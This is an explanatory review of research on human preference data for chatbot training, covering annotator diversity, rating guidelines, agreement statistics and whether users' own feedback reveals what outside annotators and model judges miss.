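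Zhang and colleagues' most useful result is that the responses annotators choose from often leave out some values. When they generated four responses independently from the same model, as developers often do, 60% to 80% of the sets had no response that leaned traditional, or none that leaned towards security. A religious annotator who sees four secular condolences can only choose the best secular one, so hiring more religious annotators would not fix this.

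To fix this, they asked one model for four responses at once and told it that these should represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one security-minded response rose from 30% to 53%. Four standard methods for adapting models then became much better at learning any of the four values. One model with this instruction did better than 21 models without it.

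Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. They balanced the samples from each country by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can see where people disagree. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing. Its annotators are far better documented than the commercial pools in Chalkidis's audit, but a public research dataset doesn't show who trains Meta's products.

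### How the choice of people changed results in PRISM

PRISM tests more directly whether it matters which people a developer asks for feedback. Kirk and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations between their 1,500 participants and 21 models. They ran separate studies in 33 countries outside Britain and the United States so that places with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. Participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

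Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. The type of conversation had a large effect on the topics, but so did some personal traits. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from anywhere else. About 11% of the links tested between traits and topics were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. If annotators write their own requests, changing the annotators may therefore change the requests too.

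The ranking of models also depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of 100 people from the same population, the order of the top ten models changed a lot. People in different regions also discussed different topics, and the topic alone could change a model's rank.

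The researchers ran a simulation to measure the effect of choosing people badly. They took the model that a small group rated highest on average and checked how well everyone else liked it. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the American and British samples, and also groups of 100 that contained only men, only White people or only people aged 45 or over.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, groups of men picked worse models for the population than mixed groups of the same size. More surprisingly, groups of White people seemed to pick slightly better models for the population as a whole but worse ones for people who weren't White, which an average over all users would not have shown.

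No choice of group could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others. PRISM probably overstates how common disagreement is in everyday use, since two thirds of its conversations were meant to be about values or controversies. Its models also date from 2023, so the rankings no longer matter much.

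### When annotators don't need to resemble users

One reply is that annotators don't need to resemble users if they apply a rule correctly. For example, accountants who check whether a chatbot's tax answers state the correct deadline don't need to match the people who asked in age or politics. Their background matters only if it affects whether they know the deadline.

This reply is right for many tasks, because it matters less whom a developer hires to check for a quality that nearly everyone wants. Before the conversations began, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to score the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with much more spread.

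The reply is weaker when the rule is vague. Reviewers of Anthropic's red-team conversations judged how far each attack had succeeded in making the model say "something bad". Agreement among the reviewers and one researcher was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to two categories. Different backgrounds may not explain the disagreement, but when the rule is this loose, the rating depends a lot on who gives it.

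| Question for the annotator | Does background matter? |
|---|---|
| Is the note to the manager two lines long? | No |
| Does the summary add facts that aren't in the article? | Very little, if the annotator reads the language well |
| Does the response insult a religious group? | Often, because members may recognise insults that others miss |
| Which reply to a bereaved person is better? | Yes, because it depends on who is grieving |

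In the third case, some people cannot apply the rule, even if everyone accepts it. In the fourth, no rule would give an answer that is right for every user. A rule can also favour one group's preferences even when annotators follow it perfectly, and then the problem is in the guidelines.

A developer who isn't sure which kind of task it has can find out by recruiting people from a group that the pool lacks, giving them the same pairs of responses and guidelines, and comparing the results. The test needs many people, not just many votes. If 100 people from each group cast one vote each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 14 percentage points. With 400 from each, the figure falls to about 7. If the groups differ on tone but not on factual errors, the developer can recruit more widely for judgments of tone and keep its existing specialists for the facts.

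## Writing rater guidelines and reading their effects

Before writing guidelines, a developer has to decide whether annotators should give their own opinions or apply a policy someone else has chosen. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. Descriptive annotation works like a survey, where different answers reflect different beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the same written policy, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying which posts people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training software to enforce its content rules needs prescriptive ones.

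Röttger and colleagues complain that most projects never choose between surveying annotators' opinions and having them apply one rule. Their annotators answer partly from the instructions and partly from their own views, so the labels serve neither purpose.

### What detailed guidelines do to agreement

To compare the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

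| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same question as the prescriptive group, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking the control group about "criteria" without spelling them out didn't raise agreement, which suggests that the details of the criteria did. The control and descriptive groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on, so people with little guidance probably fall back on their own views.

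This is good evidence that detailed guidelines can make people answer alike, at least on a yes-or-no question about short posts. It doesn't show that the prescriptive group's labels were better.

### How to read an agreement figure

Two people who guess will sometimes agree by luck. *Kappa* (κ) allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here too, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cohen's version compares two annotators, and Fleiss's version, which Röttger and colleagues used, handles more. If annotators choose between two responses and pick each half the time, chance agreement is 50%. Raw agreement of 73%, the figure for the InstructGPT labelers, would then give

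κ = (0.73 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.46

That is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. (The InstructGPT labelers could also record ties, so their true κ may differ.)

The descriptive group in the hate speech experiment had almost the same raw agreement, but a κ of only 0.20. These figures imply that its annotators chose one of the two labels about 80% of the time, so they would agree 67% of the time by chance. Comparing raw agreement between datasets is therefore misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

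Even a correctly calculated κ doesn't show whether annotators agreed because they followed a clear rule or because they shared a mistake. Experts can help find out by judging a sample without seeing the annotators' labels.

Low agreement between annotators can come from carelessness, an unclear rule or a real difference in values. Giving annotators some items twice helps check for carelessness. If they give the same answer as before 95% of the time but agree with each other only 70% of the time, carelessness is unlikely to be the cause. They may still be reading the rule differently, so the developer should ask some of them to explain their answers.

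### One request, two guidelines

In their guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these aims conflicted, labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. Labelers had put helpfulness to the user first when judging responses for the training data. Ouyang and colleagues hadn't used the final evaluation's order in training because it would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

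As an exception, the final guidelines also let raters prefer a response that was slightly less truthful or slightly less harmless if it was much more helpful and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as law or medicine.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write a message threatening to report her landlord to the tax office unless he returns her deposit. In response A, the chatbot writes the threat. In response B, it warns her that the threat could count as blackmail and offers a firm letter that mentions the small claims court.

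| | Training guidelines | Final evaluation guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Top priority | Helpfulness to the user | Truthfulness and harmlessness |
| Can A win by being more helpful? | Yes, because it does what she asked | No, because this is a legal matter |
| Preferred response | A | B |

Each label is correct under the guidelines its rater followed. If the developer pools equal numbers of each, the reward model will learn that A and B are equally good, which neither set of guidelines implies. Ouyang and colleagues changed their instructions several times during the project, as most teams probably do, so a developer should record the guideline version with every label.

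Detailed guidelines still leave a lot to the annotator's judgment. For borderline cases, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is again a descriptive question. Narrowing the question worked better for harm. Labelers at first marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the output, so the researchers switched to more specific questions, such as whether it denigrated a protected group.

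### Guidelines in recent projects

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Nvidia dataset of about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. For each pair of responses, annotators chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither as valid. They also justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but couldn't use a language model.

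Some of the guidelines contain preferences that not every user will share. For example, annotators checked whether code had enough comments to be readable, but an experienced programmer may want the bare code. For requests in other languages, annotators penalised responses in the wrong language, which should help prevent a chatbot from learning to answer Finnish requests in English.

Annotators from different companies may also use the same scale differently. Scale AI's annotators, who judged general, science and coding requests, mostly said that one response was clearly better. Annotators from Translated, who judged requests in languages other than English, more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, but the multilingual requests may also have been easier, so the responses differed less.

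Leaked documents reveal some commercial practices. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises Business Insider's review of 85 Scale AI documents, which anyone with the links could open. At least seven were confidential Google manuals about problems with its chatbot Bard, such as difficulty with complex questions. Futurism describes safety guidelines that Inc. magazine uncovered from another labelling company, Surge AI. The document, last updated in July 2024, covers medical advice, hate speech and sexual content. In one example, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people want to push an "agenda". These reports show that contractors have worked from detailed rules on contested subjects, but not how consistently they applied them or which current models were trained on the results.

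Guidelines can also be more precise than people can follow. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk choose the response that best fitted a "preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071) for helpfulness and verbosity, which means that the two count equally. The workers had little incentive to weigh the responses carefully, because they were paid one cent per comparison and would have had to finish one every three seconds to earn $12 an hour.

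### Agreement after the disagreements are gone

Wang and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference. The weighting counts a disagreement of two steps on the scale four times as much as a disagreement of one. This κ is very high for such subjective judgments, but they calculated it after filtering the data.

Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed best, then dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose five annotators give scores of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative scores favour Response 1. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, and the dataset records a fairly clear preference for Response 2. The two annotators who preferred Response 1 no longer affect the label or κ.

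Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated the same measure with every annotation included and found 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, and 0.27 for MultiPref, another public dataset. HelpSteer2's preference labels had a κ of 0.88 after filtering similar to HelpSteer3's. The two HelpSteer2 figures come from different rating questions, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer should ask for the agreement figure calculated before any filtering, because the filtered figure excludes the discarded judgments.

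### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also examined why annotators disagreed. Annotators had conflicting preferences, at least one of them strong, on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What guidelines could settle |
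|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | When to prefer a shorter answer |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% | When to use lists and headings |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Whether to reward a request for clarification |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Very little |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% | How to check facts and how much errors count |

The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about causes (κ of about 0.6). But most of the disagreements involved style or an unclear request, so it would be wrong to treat them all as careless mistakes.

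Guidelines could get raters to agree on many of these cases without making the labels more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues' final guidelines counted long, rambling answers as less helpful, which would suit the user who wanted a two-line note to her manager. But if a rule always favoured short answers, raters would agree just as often on requests from people who wanted detail.

### How guidelines shape the data

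Annotators pick up patterns from examples as well as from rules. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for which annotators had written questions to test language models. On average, about 73% of the example questions in a dataset's instructions shared a pattern, and about 61% of the questions that annotators then wrote followed it. In Quoref, a reading test, about 36% of the examples and about 59% of the collected questions asked for a name in similar words.

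To check whether those were simply the natural questions to ask, Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples. The dominant patterns became much rarer, so the examples likely caused much of the repetition.

The repetition also made some models look better than they were. On seven of the datasets, smaller models averaged 56.4 on questions that followed the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. The gap was smaller for larger models, and all the models tested are now old.

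These annotators wrote questions rather than rating responses, so the evidence applies only indirectly to preference data. But if every example of a good response in a set of guidelines has headings and bullet points, annotators may learn to reward that formatting. Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each annotator a different random selection from a varied pool of examples.

Values can enter the data even without written rules. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) examined two public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and one from Anthropic. It used GPT-4o to judge which response in each pair better fitted each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The principles conflicted on 15–20% of the pairs. On the rest, they either favoured the same response or gave no guidance.

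When the principles conflicted, annotators in Anthropic's data most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and seldom with being helpful or protecting free speech. This probably reflects what they were asked as well as their own preferences, because this part of the dataset was about avoiding harm.

When the principles agreed on which response was better, annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that annotators may have misread or ignored the text of the principles. Neither explanation is convincing, because the 21 principles came from a different project. Anthropic had largely let its annotators use their own ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness, so many may have had other reasons for their choice.

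Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o could also have misjudged which response fitted a principle. When they asked two other leading models which response was better, the models disagreed with the supposed consensus in 7–16% of cases. The human figures are therefore better evidence of how much annotators had to decide for themselves than of how often they were wrong.

### Comparing OpenAI's rules with public opinion

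OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, with the judgments of people outside the company. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four responses to each by their own preferences, without reading the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec.

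People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If the 80% was measured on pairs of responses, chance agreement would be about 50% and κ would be about 0.6.

This is only modest evidence that the public supports the Spec. The ranking model had been trained on human preference data, so its rankings might have matched people's even where the Spec is vague. Participants also had to be able to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The average could hide a group that disagreed much more often, which matters most on the subjects where agreement was low.

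OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Participants didn't vote on the changes or check whether the proposals matched what they meant.

### Direct contact with the authors

Even well-written guidelines raise questions that their writers didn't foresee. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year. The annotators wrote conversations to test chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, and corrected the chatbot's answers as they went. Seven internal annotators could message or call the researchers directly, while forty external annotators could communicate with them only through a representative of their employer.

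In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. In about four turns, the external group corrected the chatbot an average of only 1.1 times and the internal group 1.5 times. The researchers then explained what they wanted and revised the instructions, and afterward the two groups differed more.

| After the pilot | External | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.2 | 7.6 |
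| Turns with a corrected answer | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| Conversations accepted at review | 69% | 87% |
| Typical time per conversation | 30–45 minutes | 60–75 minutes |

The external figures would have been worse if the labelling company had not already rejected 309 of 800 conversations in an earlier check. If the conversations that reached review were typical of the rest, about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks.

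Direct contact may not explain the whole gap. Internal annotators were more experienced and earned an hourly wage, while external annotators were paid only for accepted conversations, which gave them a reason to hurry. The internal annotators also reviewed both groups' work and may have favoured conversations like their own. But pay and experience already differed in the pilot, when the groups did about equally well, which makes it more plausible that contact helped, though experience may have mattered more on the harder task.

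The internal annotators raised many of the problems that later appeared in the external group's work, and Rosenthal and colleagues used the internal annotators' comments to revise the external group's instructions and videos. A developer that can't reach a vendor's annotators can likewise get comments from a few annotators it can reach, and revise the guidelines before sending them to the vendor.

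But direct contact can leave rules undocumented. Ouyang and colleagues answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, so some of the rules labelers followed may never have reached the written instructions. Developers should add such answers to the guidelines so that people outside the project can see which rules produced the labels.

### Consistency and honest disagreement

The best argument for prescriptive guidelines is that people can inspect and challenge them. OpenAI makes this argument for the Model Spec, which it describes as both a shared framework for training and evaluation and a public reference point for critics. Critics have much less to challenge in a set of votes on "the better response", because nobody knows what the voters had in mind.

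Published guidelines don't show which rule produced a particular label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guidelines they used for each item. If the annotator cited the rule about legal matters when labeling the tenant's request, a reviewer could tell whether to question the rule or how the annotator applied it. This takes annotators extra time, so a project might require it only for safety decisions and a random sample of everything else.

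Consistent ratings can hide real differences between users, and so can reward models. In one of Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests, a model trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and still 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. Developers who keep every individual judgment can at least find the contested pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a range of opinions, and these were better at recognising such pairs.

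One project can call for a fixed policy on some questions and annotators' own preferences on others. The developer needs a consistent policy on whether to write the tenant's threat, and annotators should apply it even if they disagree. For the tone of a condolence message, the developer should ask annotators what they prefer and keep the full spread of answers.

That spread is informative only if enough people judge each response. If 60% of users prefer A, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will still pick B about 32% of the time. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and cite a study that recruited 641 people to judge 15 examples. Most developers could not afford this for a whole dataset, but they could for a small set of responses on which annotators have already disagreed.

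## Testing what the asking user knows that an annotator does not

The main argument for first-party judgments is that the person who made the request knows what she meant, what she has already tried and often whether the answer worked. An annotator has to guess all this from the conversation. Even a hundred annotators can judge the same response without any of them knowing what the user wanted, as with the letter to the manager.

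### What is missing from the transcript

A programmer might paste a 40-line script and an error message into a chatbot and write "fix this". The chatbot explains the error clearly and recommends updating a software library. Another user might ask how to tell her brother that she isn't coming to his wedding. The chatbot suggests phoning him first and drafts a warm message that blames work.

| Missing from the transcript | Script | Wedding |
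|---|---|---|
| What the user meant | She needs today's report, not a better script | She wants to avoid a quarrel, not to explain herself |
| What she has tried | Updating the library, which her employer blocks | A phone call, which ended badly |
| Her circumstances | The script runs on an old office server | The real reason is money, and her brother suspects it |
| When she will know if the answer worked | After running the script | After her brother replies, perhaps days later |

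An annotator would probably approve of both answers, and both are useless to the people who asked.

Users don't have all of this knowledge when they click, though. If the programmer clicks thumbs up as soon as she has read the explanation, she is judging whether the fix looks right, which an annotator could do as well or better. Her click can reflect what she meant and what she had already tried, but not whether the fix works. If she comes back ten minutes later and types "same error", she is reporting the outcome.

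Annotators can sometimes find out what the user knows. One who has the same software versions could run the script and see that it fails, but no annotator can find out how the brother will react. The user knows more about her own needs and circumstances, but she may still be wrong about facts.

### The precedent in web search

Search engine researchers faced this problem long before chatbots, because they also rely on people to judge results for somebody else's query. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three groups of judges. "Gold" judges were experts who had written the search topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not written them, and "bronze" judges were non-experts who had not written them either.

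The groups often disagreed about which documents were relevant. Changing the judges also made small but consistent differences to the search systems' scores and rankings. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be an adequate substitute for the others. Because bronze judges lacked both expertise and authorship, this conclusion doesn't show how much authorship alone matters. Comparing gold and silver judges is closer to comparing a user with an expert annotator.

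Other research found that rankings of systems vary less between judges than single judgments do. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1998 experiment in which rankings based on different judges had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.94, meaning that about 97% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated this kind of test on a newer collection, where queries often come without a written explanation, and again found low agreement between judges but stable rankings.

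Rankings of systems can stay the same even when annotators misunderstand requests, because the misunderstandings often lower every system's score about equally. This is less likely if one system is unusually good at working out what people mean, since annotators who misread the request would score that system too low. Thomas and colleagues give the example of people who type a company's name because they want to reach its website. Judges who don't realise this won't give a search engine a higher score for putting that site first.

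Thomas and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, also tested how well several kinds of third-party judge predicted the preferences of real Bing searchers. The searchers were Microsoft employees and contractors doing their normal searches, and members of the public who sent feedback. They marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search. Their ratings gave the researchers about 2.5 million pairs of results, in about ten languages, in which the searcher had rated one result above the other.

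| Judge | Accuracy compared with typical crowdworkers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowdworkers | – | 1 |
| Best crowdworkers, with training and close supervision | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

The spread among the human judges suggests that third parties can learn a good deal about what searchers want. But Thomas and colleagues give only relative accuracy, so we can't tell how often any of these groups was wrong. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because the researchers tried many prompts and kept the best one.

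The test also made the judges' task easier than an annotator's usually is, because the searchers had already written down some of what only they knew. Bing's collection included a description of what each searcher needed, and Thomas and colleagues say their labels would be less accurate without it.

A second experiment tested how much such notes help, using a public collection in which the people who wrote the topics had also judged the documents. For the query "hubble telescope achievements", the topic's writer noted that pages only about the telescope's faults and repairs don't count. Giving GPT-4 such notes raised its agreement with the topic writers by an average of 0.06 in kappa. Asking it to score topic and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall score raised agreement by 0.21.

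So a better method of judging helped more than the authors' notes did. Thomas and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may already have had enough information about these public topics to predict what the notes would say. It would have no information about the brother's wedding, so a note from the user would probably matter much more there.

### Predicting what chatbot users liked

Hong and colleagues ran a similar test on chatbot responses, using logs from the Chinese assistant whose dislikes they had counted. They collected 1,000 responses with positive user feedback and 1,000 with negative feedback, then asked 26 language models to tell the two apart from the conversation alone. Random guessing would be right half the time.

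| Judge | All cases correct | Good responses recognised | Bad responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Model trained on user ratings | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| Three human annotators | 66–74% | 56–76% | 72–76% |

All 26 models judged responses too generously. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score but still missed more than a third of the bad responses. The most common failing among the bad responses was wordiness or repetition, at 34%, while factual errors accounted for 11%. Whether an answer is too long depends on what the user wanted, so an outsider could plausibly miss this problem.

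The trained model learned from the roughly 17,000 rated responses that Hong and colleagues had gathered from the same assistant. Out of 1,000 bad responses, it caught 109 more than Claude did, but it also rejected 70 more of the good ones. Its flags would be less reliable in a product where most responses are good. If 80% of responses satisfied users, users would have liked about half of the responses it flagged as bad.

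The human annotators had each worked in customer service call centres for over three years. They judged 50 cases each, half of them good, with no examples or practice. They caught most of the bad responses but also rejected many that users had liked. (The paper doesn't give their success rate on good responses, but the other two figures imply the range in the table.) With 50 cases, each annotator's overall score has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the test can't show whether people or models are better at this task.

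Experienced outsiders do often disagree with the user, in a combined 31% of cases. Not all of that disagreement comes from the user's private knowledge, because some users click carelessly and some annotators misread conversations. The models also didn't make full use of the conversation, which explains part of their failure. Two changes improved their results without giving them any new information about the user. When Hong and colleagues told five models to work out what sort of person was asking before judging, accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average. With more reasoning, Claude caught 61.5% of bad responses, up from 50%.

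The way Hong and colleagues built their test probably made users look more predictable than they are. A language model screened the cases and dropped those whose feedback signal seemed doubtful or unrepresentative. This may well have removed cases where a user disliked a response for a reason that wasn't visible in the conversation. In such cases, users have the most knowledge that annotators lack. Some of the labels may also be guesses about what users thought, because the researchers treated behaviour such as repeating a question as a sign of dissatisfaction. As with the dislike counts, all the users were volunteers.

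Hong and colleagues also report that people agree with their trained model. Five experts compared pairs of responses, one that the model had rated good and one it had rated bad, and preferred the "good" one 83% of the time. This test covered only 30 pairs, which the researchers had chosen because the model's ratings of the two responses clearly differed. More importantly, the experts hadn't made the requests, so the result doesn't show whether the users who made them would agree with the model.

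Such agreement can also depend on which model does the judging. When GPT-5.2 compared responses from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it chose GPT-5.1's 81% of the time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same two models, it chose its own responses 84% of the time. Without the users' preferences, a developer would have no good way to decide between these results.

### A dispute over written feedback

When users type what was wrong, they reveal some of their private knowledge in the conversation. Researchers disagree about how much a model can gain from it.

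Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena in which a user had objected to an answer. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two replacements for the answer, one using the request, the old answer and the objection, and the other using only the request. A reward model scored both replacements.

On the Chatbot Arena conversations, the replacement written with feedback won 48% of the time when the reward model received the user's objection along with the original request, and 19% of the time when it received only the request. The responses were the same in both tests, so the 29-point difference came entirely from including the objection. An annotator who sees only the original request also judges without knowing the objection.

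But even the informed reward model didn't score the replacement written with feedback higher. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini was also given the old answer, usually from a much weaker model, and may have kept some of that answer's faults. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the objection.

Liu and colleagues next trained two small models on 20,000 replacements of each kind, taken from conversations where the user had objected. GPT-4 scored the models' answers on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 short questions, and WildBench, a benchmark of longer and more detailed requests.

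| Conversations | Model trained | MT-Bench, without → with feedback | WildBench, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Feedback helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training taught models to guess at users' unstated wishes, which makes responses worse when a request is already clear and complete.

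This explanation is plausible, because the models learned to give the revised answer in reply to the original request. If a user asks for a chart and then complains that an axis has no label, labelling axes from the start will please nearly everyone. If she asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the model should not learn to give everyone vegan recipes. The data selection was also noisy. When Liu and colleagues checked their automatic detector on conversations they had labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

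Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the judges fail to detect its usefulness. They took 1,000 cases from public conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and had a model revise the answer once with the objection and once without it. Both revisions started from the old answer, so this comparison is cleaner than Liu and colleagues'.

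Gemini 3.1 Pro first received the objection and judged whether each revision had dealt with it. Then, with the objection withheld, it chose the better of the two revisions. The last two columns of the table cover only the decisive cases, where the revision with feedback had dealt with the objection and the other had not.

| Model that revised the answer | Objection resolved without feedback | Objection resolved with feedback | Decisive cases | Judge preferred the fix |
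|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% | 215 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% | 274 | 54% |

The gain in resolved objections is partly a result of the test's design, because a model that knows the objection can make the change that the judge then checks for. If a user objected to a correct answer and the model gave in, this would also count as a success. The last column is more interesting because it suggests that a strong model often can't recognise what the user would consider a fix unless told.

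That conclusion depends on whether the decisive cases were in fact decisive. When a person checked 63 of the judge's decisions about real objections, kappa was only 0.24. If both the person and the judge had answered "resolved" 80% of the time, they would have agreed on about 76% of cases. Errors in one case out of four could wrongly put many pairs in the decisive group, so the 34% and 54% are rough.

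Don-Yehiya and colleagues also filtered out 52% of the objections, such as the one about the vegan recipe, because they didn't seem to apply to other people who might ask the same question. The filter makes sense for training a model that serves everyone, but it removes much of what only the user could know. Most of the remaining objections presumably concerned errors or omissions that a good annotator could also have found. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judges overlook real faults than that users know things others can't.

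A second experiment avoided the measurement problem. The researchers planted errors in strong answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic. For example, they changed a command to delete inactive accounts so that it deleted all accounts. A model then wrote short complaints like those a user might type. A person's checks of whether a revision had fixed the error agreed well with the judge's decisions (kappa of 0.81).

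In the decisive cases, the judge preferred the corrected answer 55% of the time when the large model had written the revisions, and 81% of the time when the small model had. The judge's preference for polish may explain some of its mistakes, because revisions made without feedback changed style more often, while those made with feedback changed content more often. The result is good evidence that model judges miss errors. The experiment's measurements are reliable, but it doesn't test private knowledge, since any competent programmer could have spotted the command to delete all accounts. The experiment with real users does test private knowledge, but measures it poorly.

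The planted errors do give a sense of how much information a complaint contains:

| What the complaint included | Gain in errors fixed, large model | Gain in errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | +9 points | +32 points |
| What the problem was | +6 points | +17 points |
| Only that the answer was wrong | +3 points | +10 points |

A thumbs down is most like the last row, but the gains from a real one could be even smaller because every complaint in this experiment was correct.

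The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, a judge that wasn't shown the user's objection undervalued the answer that addressed it. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on the feedback, so they haven't shown that biased judging explains the losses on WildBench. Neither team asked the users who had objected which of the two new answers they preferred.

### Measuring the gap in a product

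A developer can find out what users know that annotators don't by asking the users. In one design, the developer recruits a random sample of users, and each writes a sentence about what they need before the response appears. The users then say whether the response met that need. One group of annotators judges the same responses from the conversation alone, and another group also reads the user's sentence. The next day, the users see the conversation again and give a second verdict.

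With 500 conversations, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Second judgment | Agreement with the user's first verdict |
|---|---|
| Annotators with the conversation only | 70% |
| Annotators with the conversation and the user's sentence | 82% |
| The same users, a day later | 90% |

Here, the sentence closes 12 of the 20 points between uninformed annotators' agreement with users and users' agreement with themselves. The developer could therefore get much of the benefit of first-party judgment by asking users to explain more. If the sentence had raised agreement only to 72%, the remaining gap would have to come from something else, such as taste, annotators' mistakes or circumstances that users didn't think to mention.

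Users have to write the sentence about what they want before they see the response. Otherwise they will write things like "I wanted two lines, not an essay", which reveals their verdict. Writing the sentence may also lead some users to make a clearer request than they normally would, so the developer should collect the sentence after the request is sent and not show it to the chatbot.

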